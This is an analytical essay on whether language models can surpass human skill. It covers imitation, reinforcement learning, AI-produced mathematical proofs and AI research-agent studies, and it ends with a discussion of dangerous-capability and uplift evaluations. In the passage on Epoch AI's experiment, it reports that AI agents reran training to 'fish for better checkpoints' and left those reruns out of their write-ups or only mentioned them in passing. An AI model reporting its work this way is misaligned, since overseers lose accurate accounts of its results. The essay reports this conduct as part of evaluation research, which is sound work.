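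Suppose that each of these experts is right 90% of the time in her own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and that each writes 80% of the text about her own field. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, either expert would score 60%. A model that imitates the text perfectly, without lowering the temperature, would score

$$0.8\times90\%+0.2\times30\%=78\%.$$

If the experts wrote equally often about both fields, the model would score 60%, as they do. Abreu and colleagues prove more generally that a model trained on two experts can outperform both only if the one who is better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it. In their simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Pooling can also make answers worse, since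 the same model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer, as Cunningham notes.

A model that matches the hydrologist on water and the entomologist on insects is better overall than either of them, but it doesn't beat either in her own field. Cunningham distinguishes these two standards and considers the harder one, beating the best person on every kind of question, more interesting. A model can't meet that standard just by copying the right expert for each question.

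One way a model can go beyond its sources is by combining facts that no single person knows, as with the two papers about formic acid. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that linked a fact known to one simulated expert with a fact known to another. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% correctly, while simple guessing strategies got 20%. The model got more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a model trained by imitation can give answers that none of its sources could have given, though in this experiment it did so unreliably.

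Cunningham also suggests that a model might notice patterns that people have missed. In his hypothetical example, a model trained on centuries of astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had described. In 2023 he knew of no clear case in which a language model had found such a pattern.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a different argument against the idea that human text limits a model to human skill in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine having to predict the next word of everything on the internet, which probably includes a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but someone who has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is much harder than multiplying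 when the numbers are large.

A model that predicted such lists perfectly could factor numbers that the lists' writers could not. This undermines the first premise, because predicting text perfectly may take more skill than its writers had. The same is true of text that reports events. To predict a recorded temperature, for example, a model has to forecast the weather, which is harder than reading a thermometer.

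Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being human. But a model can train on a task without mastering it. Nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers, so a model predicting the prime factors of one will probably spread its guesses over many primes and get most of them wrong. People never master their own prediction task either, which is to predict what they will sense next. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the two tasks and argues that being trained to predict does not settle what kind of thing a system is. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training still rewards better prediction beyond human skill, but not that any particular model has exceeded human skill.

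A model might also predict well and still give ordinary answers. In Cunningham's example, someone asks a model trained on astronomical records where Venus will be on 16 June. The model may answer as a contemporary astronomer would, with the same errors. If the prompt is instead the beginning of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best continuation is Venus's actual position.

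*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that imitation can hide skill in this way. It studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts what a player of a given rating would do, in positions where the network predicted a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Maia-2's internal state contained the same information about threats and other features of the position at every rating. Retraining only the last layer, which turns this internal state into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The experiment shows that a network imitating a beginner can still have most of what it needs to play well. It does not show skill beyond that of the people Maia-2 learned from, because the network already predicted the correct moves for strong players.

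Imitators often fall well short of the people they copy. *CHSM8* (2026) describes further training copies of a chess network on the moves of 14 leading players, past and present, with one player per copy. All the copies stayed within 40 rating points of the original network. Language models showed a similar problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned its style and little of its ability, except on tasks common in the training examples.

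### Rewarding results instead of resemblance

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning that automatically checks answers and rewards correct ones, whether or not a person would have written them. In board games, this kind of training isn't limited to human skill, and programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves are far better than any person. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses self-play to improve a chess network that had learned by copying a stronger program that searches many moves ahead. The moves that program rates highly are only a rough guide to which moves will win for a network that doesn't search, and the network gets into positions that the stronger program's games seldom reach. Rewarding the network for winning its own games addresses both problems.

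Language models start from human text, and there are far more possible proofs than a model could ever try at random. It is therefore less clear that reinforcement learning can take them somewhere new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

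| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. Reinforcement learning made the models much better at solving problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts rose. On one set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, and that the models had lost some abilities.

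*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) links the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If no correct attempt at such a problem turns up during training, there is nothing to reward, and the model can lose the ability to solve it while improving on others. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare solutions.

An early reply to Yue and colleagues was that base models may reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for whether the reasoning is correct, and argues that reinforcement learning improves reasoning by this standard. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems the models solved. They found at least one sound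 solution for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that lucky guesses explain the whole result. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and it is very hard to pass a full set of software tests by guessing.

More importantly, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with base models, not with people. A base model might find a proof that no mathematician has found, but only once in a thousand attempts. Training it to succeed every time would give it a superhuman skill, even though the training would only make an existing behaviour more common.

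Greater reliability should also count as a gain in ability. If a capability is something a model can do reliably, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts doesn't have it, unless a scaffold can check the attempts and pick out the successful one. Small gains in reliability matter a lot on long tasks. An expert who makes mistakes on 5% of steps almost never completes 100 steps without an error, but one who makes mistakes on 0.1% does so about 90% of the time.

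Yue and colleagues found that imitation could extend the range of problems a model can solve. A small model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. This result differs from that of Gudibande and colleagues, perhaps because the training examples contained full working and came from mathematics, the subject of the test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that imitation only brings out existing abilities while reinforcement learning creates new ones, and recommends asking whether a particular course of training expands what the model can do.

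### Building new skills from old ones

It is hard to know which abilities a large model had before reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, avoided this problem by teaching small models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Doing the first and then the second turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. The models learned to do each operation almost perfectly. Some also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train all of them on problems with two to four operations.

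The table shows success with one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Combined examples seen beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Two of the models could do both operations but learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen some combined examples, because they never succeeded and so were never rewarded. Even a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. A few rare successes were apparently enough for Gemma to learn without such examples. According to the logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning.

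Where training worked, it often enabled the model to solve more problems, as well as making it more reliable on those it already solved. After 100 combined examples, Qwen3 could solve 18% of the test problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 48%. Qu argues that researchers had disagreed earlier because they started from models in different states. If a base model already solves most problems occasionally, training can improve little except its reliability.

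Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the clearest evidence of a model building new procedures. They trained a small network to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". With these two rules, it could shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The harder problems needed more of these steps than the network had room to write. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the test problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

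It did this by learning shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in its earlier training, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The reward depended only on the final letter and the format, so the network could also have earned it with invalid steps. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that valid shortcuts became more common as training went on. A comparison network that only imitated its own successful attempts learned many more invalid steps, because it also copied any invalid steps in those attempts.

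They got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The model also used a shortcut that training had neither shown nor required, and applied it correctly on 7 of 9 circuits. In both experiments, the problems were hard mainly because of the limit on length, and the original network might have solved more of them with a higher limit. The new skill is therefore like a mathematician's standard trick, which saves steps she could have written out but can still determine whether she solves a long problem in time.

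Other results are mixed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models became good at separate mathematical skills but usually failed problems that combined two of them, and scored close to zero on most tests that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to longer ones, but had no effect if the model had never seen any parts combined. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks from the start because this also improves the separate skills.

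The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model. According to Qu, this improved results whether the model had one attempt or many, whereas reinforcement learning after a stage of imitation mainly improved reliability.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final results earn a reward, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many checked attempts to improve much on the base model. However, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that if rewards are correct and frequent enough, training can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

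### Where a ceiling remains

The imitation ceiling therefore holds only under narrow conditions. For a model trained purely on prediction, the second premise fails whenever the model picks its most likely answer and people make different mistakes. The third premise fails when people write mostly about what they know best, because the model then copies different people on different questions. Even the first premise is doubtful, since predicting text perfectly could take more skill than writing it. Learning from human text still limits a model's ability to correct mistakes that nearly everyone makes. If a false belief is common among experts and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, a model that predicts their answers will repeat it.

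The fourth premise is false as a general rule, because reinforcement learning can build procedures that a model did not have. When answers can be checked automatically, the model's skill is limited by whether it ever succeeds and whether the check is correct, and neither depends directly on human skill. Models are therefore most likely to surpass their human sources in mathematics and programming, where checking is comparatively easy, and mathematical discoveries by AI fit that expectation.

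When the reward comes from human ratings, a model's skill is limited by the quality people can recognise, which can be well above what they can produce. Cunningham cites a study in which developers trained a model on human judgments of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human ones 70% of the time. But raters can't reward a model for avoiding a mistake they don't notice, so in subjects where nobody can check the answer, shared human errors may persist through both stages of training.

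Human writing remains important even when a model exceeds human skill. Two of Qu's three models made no progress until someone showed them a few worked combinations, and a language model trained on text has already seen a vast number of them. The people who wrote that text can take much of the credit for the first successes that reinforcement learning built on, but less for the shortcuts the model found afterwards, which may appear nowhere in the text.

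## Forecasts that assume such a limit, and how they have fared

Many people expect language models to stop improving near human skill, and some versions of this forecast have already failed. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel (2026) recalls hearing from smart, well-informed people that such AI was close to a ceiling and would not do impressive work even in physics. Von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that he expected to be extremely demanding, and Claude did it within a month.

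That result counts against what those people told von Hippel, but a forecast of a ceiling can mean at least three things:

- Scaling up text prediction will stall near human level.
- Language models of any kind will stall there, whatever further training they get.
- Going beyond human level requires a system that learns from its own experience.

If a model outperformed the best people after being trained only to predict text, that would refute all three forecasts, but if it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, that would refute only the forecast about language models of any kind.

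### Who has predicted what

In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "'scaling' won't change this". They used "scaling" to mean adding data and computing power to current designs. Those designs already included training on human ratings and early reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The forecast was also about whether a system can explore the world and set its own goals. So it isn't quite a forecast that text prediction will stall, though people sometimes cite it as one. Farrell and colleagues set no limit on how hard a theorem a model could prove, although they did expect models to be weakest in new situations.

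In 2025, David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that AI was approaching the limit of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They argued that most further progress would come from systems learning through their own actions. Such a system can start from a language model.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI because they learn too little about the physical world from text.

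The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a narrower claim in 2025 and 2026. He accepts that language models have deep and wide knowledge, but he doubts that they can invent new fields and then build further fields on top of them, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. He thinks that millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years would not develop new sciences.

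A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to record anything it discovers in its notes. Byrnes compares this to asking people who have never seen linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next. However good the notes were, an hour would be too short to absorb the new concepts and add to them. Developers could let the models update their weights instead, but the models would then need a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones. They could not learn this by imitation, because nobody has yet written about the new field.

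Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, more like the brain, to overcome this limit and then to exceed human ability with little further research, so he does not find the limit reassuring.

### Checking whether a solution was already in print

A solution to an open problem is evidence against a limit on the model's abilities only if the model did not find it in its training data or on the web. Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical problems, and some stayed on lists of open problems after someone had solved them. In 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician who runs the main list called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the answers were already in published papers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, 14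 of which turned out to be in earlier papers.

The other 18 may be new, but a better search could still find some in print. An old paper may state the result in different terms or prove something more general that implies it. But a published solution does not prove that the model copied it, since a model may rediscover a result it never saw, as people often do. Retraining the model without the paper would show whether it could find the result on its own, but this is far too expensive for a large model.

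Mathematicians can still learn a good deal by comparing the two proofs. If both use the same unusual step, the model probably took it from the paper, directly or indirectly. If the arguments have little in common, the model more likely found its own. A paper that appeared after the model's training data ends can have influenced the answer only through a search tool or a user. If the system had a search tool, the log should list what the system read.

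The unit distance problem is a much better case for originality. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only barely faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, which Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, so the model drew on human work that did not already contain the answer. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, which suggests that it was not far beyond their abilities once they had seen it.

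A search for the theorem alone can also miss a debt to earlier work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluids. It then corrected the announcement to acknowledge Spanish mathematicians who had developed the approach. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) quotes them as saying, "The method is ours." They deserve a large share of the credit, but the case still counts against a ceiling because neither they nor anyone else had finished the proof.

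This is why some mathematicians want problems that known methods cannot solve. Thomas Bloom, who is on the editorial board of a benchmark of open problems, hopes that an AI "will have to invent new techniques" to make progress on many of them (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

### A strange new code

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many variables. Each variable takes one of $k$ values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. If it is possible to satisfy every constraint, finding a solution is easy: choose a value for one variable and follow the constraints to the rest. The conjecture says that the problem becomes extremely hard if even a few constraints have to fail. For every small $\varepsilon>0$, there is some $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where

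$$\text{the best solution satisfies at least } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the constraints}$$

from puzzles where

$$\text{the best solution satisfies at most } \varepsilon \text{ of them}.$$

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the task is to tell a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is 1% solvable.

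On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by an internal model, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and her husband, Scott Aaronson, published some of her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code spreads information over many symbols, so that someone can test it by reading only a few. Moshkovitz called this one "some alien craziness", different from both the "long code" and the "short code".

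She was much less impressed with the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results, and she could not read it without help from an AI. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

These are one expert's comments from the night of the release, but they are good evidence about where the idea came from. Someone who has spent years on the problem would probably recognise a construction that others had tried, even if a literature search missed the paper.

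One obvious possible source for the model's main idea was a 95-page proof of a weaker relative of the conjecture, which Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students posted on 14 September, three weeks before OpenAI's release. Their proof also uses a new code, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). But according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), they posted it early because Minzer had heard on 11 September that OpenAI already had a proof. If those rumours were right, the preprint cannot have been the source.

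In the same release, OpenAI's model also answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its qubits if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary, non-quantum answers. The model proved that it could. Aaronson says most people in the field expected the opposite, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer.

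OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers in the release within a day because of a sign error. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Even when a proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, someone still has to check that it proves the right statement.

### A counterexample, and a proof nobody has read

The invariant subspace problem shows why this matters. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers leaves the direction of at least one line unchanged. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, this lets mathematicians break a transformation into simpler parts. The open question was whether something similar is always true in infinitely many dimensions. If $T$ is a bounded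 operator on a separable Hilbert space $H$ (an infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles make sense), must there be a closed subspace $M$ with

$$\{0\}\neq M\neq H\quad\text{and}\quad T(M)\subseteq M\,?$$

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude research model, an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined, so the model could have learned from those. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore checked that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. It was, and the proof passed three independent checkers.

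The origin of the ideas is much harder to trace in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026. Six checkers accept the proof, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, but Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works. The model did not copy a finished proof, because no human had one. But until people can follow the argument, nobody can say how much of it comes from existing papers. The proof is therefore strong evidence about the ceiling on models' abilities, but it gives little basis for deciding whom to credit.

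After these results, the forecast that language models of any kind will stall near human level is false for mathematics. Its defenders could reply that the models are persistent rather than skilled, and that we hear mainly about their successes. They would be partly right. When OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi). We can't tell from the published proofs how often a model succeeds. But Aaronson counts 372 major results in the October release alone, and a model that settles questions experts had worked on for decades has gone beyond what those experts had managed, even if it is unreliable.

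### Why a limit on pure imitation could still exist

None of this refutes the forecast that scaled-up text prediction will stall. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the October proofs to an "unreleased internal OpenAI model", and Anthropic's counterexample came from another internal model. The companies do not seem to have published how they trained these models. Developers often train models for mathematics using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so it would be surprising if either model had learned only by predicting text.

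If reinforcement learning did play a large part, the proofs fit Silver and Sutton's forecast, but they don't show that experience was necessary. To show that, someone would have to find that comparable models trained without it could not do the same work.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which provides some indirect evidence. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. This suggests that training models to reason at length has added a lot. But the comparison is rough, because the other models also have post-training and companies may have put less effort into them. The models without such reasoning were also still improving, which they would not do if they had reached a ceiling.

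A more direct test would give a base model a great many attempts at an open problem and have a proof checker mark them, much as Yue and colleagues did with problems that people had already solved. An invented example shows why this might fail in practice even if no ceiling exists in principle. Suppose a proof requires 50 good decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of finding the proof in one attempt is

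$$0.5^{50}\approx 10^{-15},$$

so it would need about a million billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, the chance becomes

$$0.95^{50}\approx 8\%,$$

and about 13 attempts are enough on average. The base model could write the proof in the sense that it gives it some probability, but nobody would ever see it do so. Someone who predicted that prediction alone would stall could fairly claim to have been right about such a model.

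### Rediscovering a training method

AI research has been harder for these models than mathematics. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

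By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method. It also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Yet in July 2026, Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. A model can therefore far exceed human achievement in one subject while falling well short of it in another.

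Epoch AI's task had a clear test of success, a benchmark score, just as proofs do. But a proof checker gives the same verdict every time, while training runs vary by chance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs, and the best score from several runs overstates how good the method is. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5's working described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns.

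By the time Epoch AI finished, companies had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not identify the method as SDPO, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Without that clue, its method might have looked like an independent discovery. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after some bad results. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Lack of originality was therefore only part of the problem, since the models could not fully implement an idea that was already available to them.

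### An open question and six days to answer it

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a broader test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be in the training data or on the web, and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its usual input. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a further budget for experiments.

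The authors gave the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing environment. They also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

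Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same problems, so the scaffold was probably not the main cause. But the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way.

Before the results came in, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents did not, so even people who study these systems closely can misjudge their limits.

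Both studies support the view that language models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, are still worse than good researchers at open-ended work. They provide little evidence about text prediction alone, because these models had much more training than that. They are also weak evidence of a ceiling, since a low score at one time does not show that scores have stopped rising. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have done. In November 2026, after both studies, the evaluation group METR published an assessment whose title states its main finding, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

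The results fit the forecast about experience fairly well. The agents received plenty of feedback but made poor use of it, and further training on research projects might help. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could supply the reward, because they consistently rejected the weak drafts. But the experiment included no good papers, so the reviewers might reject good ones too.

### Learning that builds on itself

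Byrnes's claim is the hardest to test, because no experiment has lasted long enough. A new code for one theorem is a new concept, but his claim is about concepts that build on one another until they form a new field. The Riemann proof might contain something like this, since an argument of 17.4 million lines presumably has many layers of intermediate results. If those results rest on new ideas, the model has handled much more unfamiliar material than Byrnes would expect. If most of the proof is routine calculation, it doesn't count against his view.

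Models are also getting better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a particular board game. This is evidence against the view that language models cannot learn from experience after training. But ten games is a very short history, and people designed the game. It would be more relevant to Byrnes's claim if a later model developed the strange code from the Unique Games proof into a general theory and used that theory to solve problems nobody had connected with it.

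## What dangerous-capability evaluations should measure

A company about to release a model needs to know both what the model can do and what other people could do with it. Harding and Sharadin treat these as separate kinds of claim and leave open when one supports the other. A model's abilities often don't pass to its users.

A user may fail with a capable model because she asks the wrong question, can't tell good advice from bad, or lacks the practice to follow it. She may also succeed with a model that would fail alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks that were outside the consultants' own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants given ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher than the control group on three tasks, but lower than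 expert data scientists. Afterwards, there was no evidence that they had become better at answering technical questions without it. Their ability to do the tasks depended on combining their work with ChatGPT's, and they would presumably have lost most of it without access.

Prompts make the distinction harder to apply. HELM, a framework for comparing models, gives every model the same prompts, partly because its designers see prompting as something users do. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses claims about models with claims about users. Suppose a model writes working malware only in response to a strange prompt that one user in 10,000 would think of. The model can write malware, but a typical user can't get it to do so. That could change quickly if somebody published the prompt.

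### When recall is enough to do harm

Dangerous instructions work just as well if a model recites them from a document in its training data as they do if it figures them out itself. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin, their vase expert. If Kevin had only memorised the labels, he would lack the general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer could still employ him to detect them as long as he had seen every vase before. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a test may be very useful to someone who needs exactly those answers.

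Recall is a much weaker guide to how a model will do on new tasks. If the user's first attempt fails, she will need advice about her own mistake, and that advice may not appear in any document. A model that could only recite would then be little help. The perturbation test can help evaluators distinguish recitation from a more general skill, but a model that fails the test may still be dangerous.

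### Three measurements

Evaluators can test a model alone, the best system they can build around it, or people who use it. Each measurement suits a different view of what deserves credit for an ability.

| Measurement | View of credit it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's score on its own | The trained model has the ability | What tools, better prompts or a skilled user would add |
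| A system's score after strong elicitation | The model and scaffold have it together | Whether a likely attacker could build that system or use its output |
| Uplift over people with internet access | The model mostly passes on what people have written | Knowledge that the model shares with the internet |

Measuring uplift suits the third view because it compares the model with another way of finding what the same authors wrote. If a chatbot is a new kind of library, as Farrell and colleagues suggest, evaluations should measure how much more it helps people than the old kind does.

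Suppose that 10% of people complete a task with no aid, 30% with the internet, and 45% with the internet and a model. The uplift is

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{internet and model})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{internet})=45\%-30\%=15\text{ points}.$$

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model holds only 15 points' worth of help. To find that out, the evaluators need a fourth group with the model and no internet. Here are two possible results:

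| Success with the model only | What the model adds to no aid | What the internet then adds |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 32 points | 3 points |
| 25% | 15 points | 20 points |

In the first row, the model holds most of what the internet supplied, while in the second the two help in separate ways. The uplift over the internet is 15 points in both rows, which is the right figure for a company that wants to know how much its release would change things while the internet stays as it is. The difference between the rows would matter if governments had the most dangerous pages taken offline. If the internet became useless for the task, success would fall from 45% to 42% in the first row and to 25% in the second.

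### "It is already online"

People who doubt that language models add much danger often argue that the models learned from public text, where anyone determined enough to misuse the information could find it anyway. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) states a version of this view, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 to support the claim that general-purpose models pose only a marginal biological risk beyond internet search. It describes specialised biological and chemical tools that AI agents can operate as a greater concern.

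If a single web page gives a complete answer and any search engine finds it, a model that recites the page adds very little risk. Testing whether a model can state a dangerous fact may therefore exaggerate the risk.

But most difficult tasks don't depend on one page. Someone has to know what to look for, recognise which of several conflicting sources is right, combine what they find, and work out what went wrong when the result fails. People spend years acquiring these abilities. A law library contains nearly everything a barrister needs to know, yet few people could win a case by using one. If a model can do the finding, combining and troubleshooting, it adds something its sources did not provide, even if every fact it uses is public.

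The best way to measure how much a model adds to what people can do is to give it to some people and compare them with others who have only the internet.

### Trials on a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks came from eight sets of biology questions and problems that could be done entirely on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Some participants could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had to rely on the internet. The study was only partly randomised, because 10 participants alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, were randomly assigned to one.

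The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats it in that form. The figure is an odds ratio, however, which compares the odds of success rather than the success rates. If $p_1$ is the success rate with models and $p_0$ the rate without, then

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

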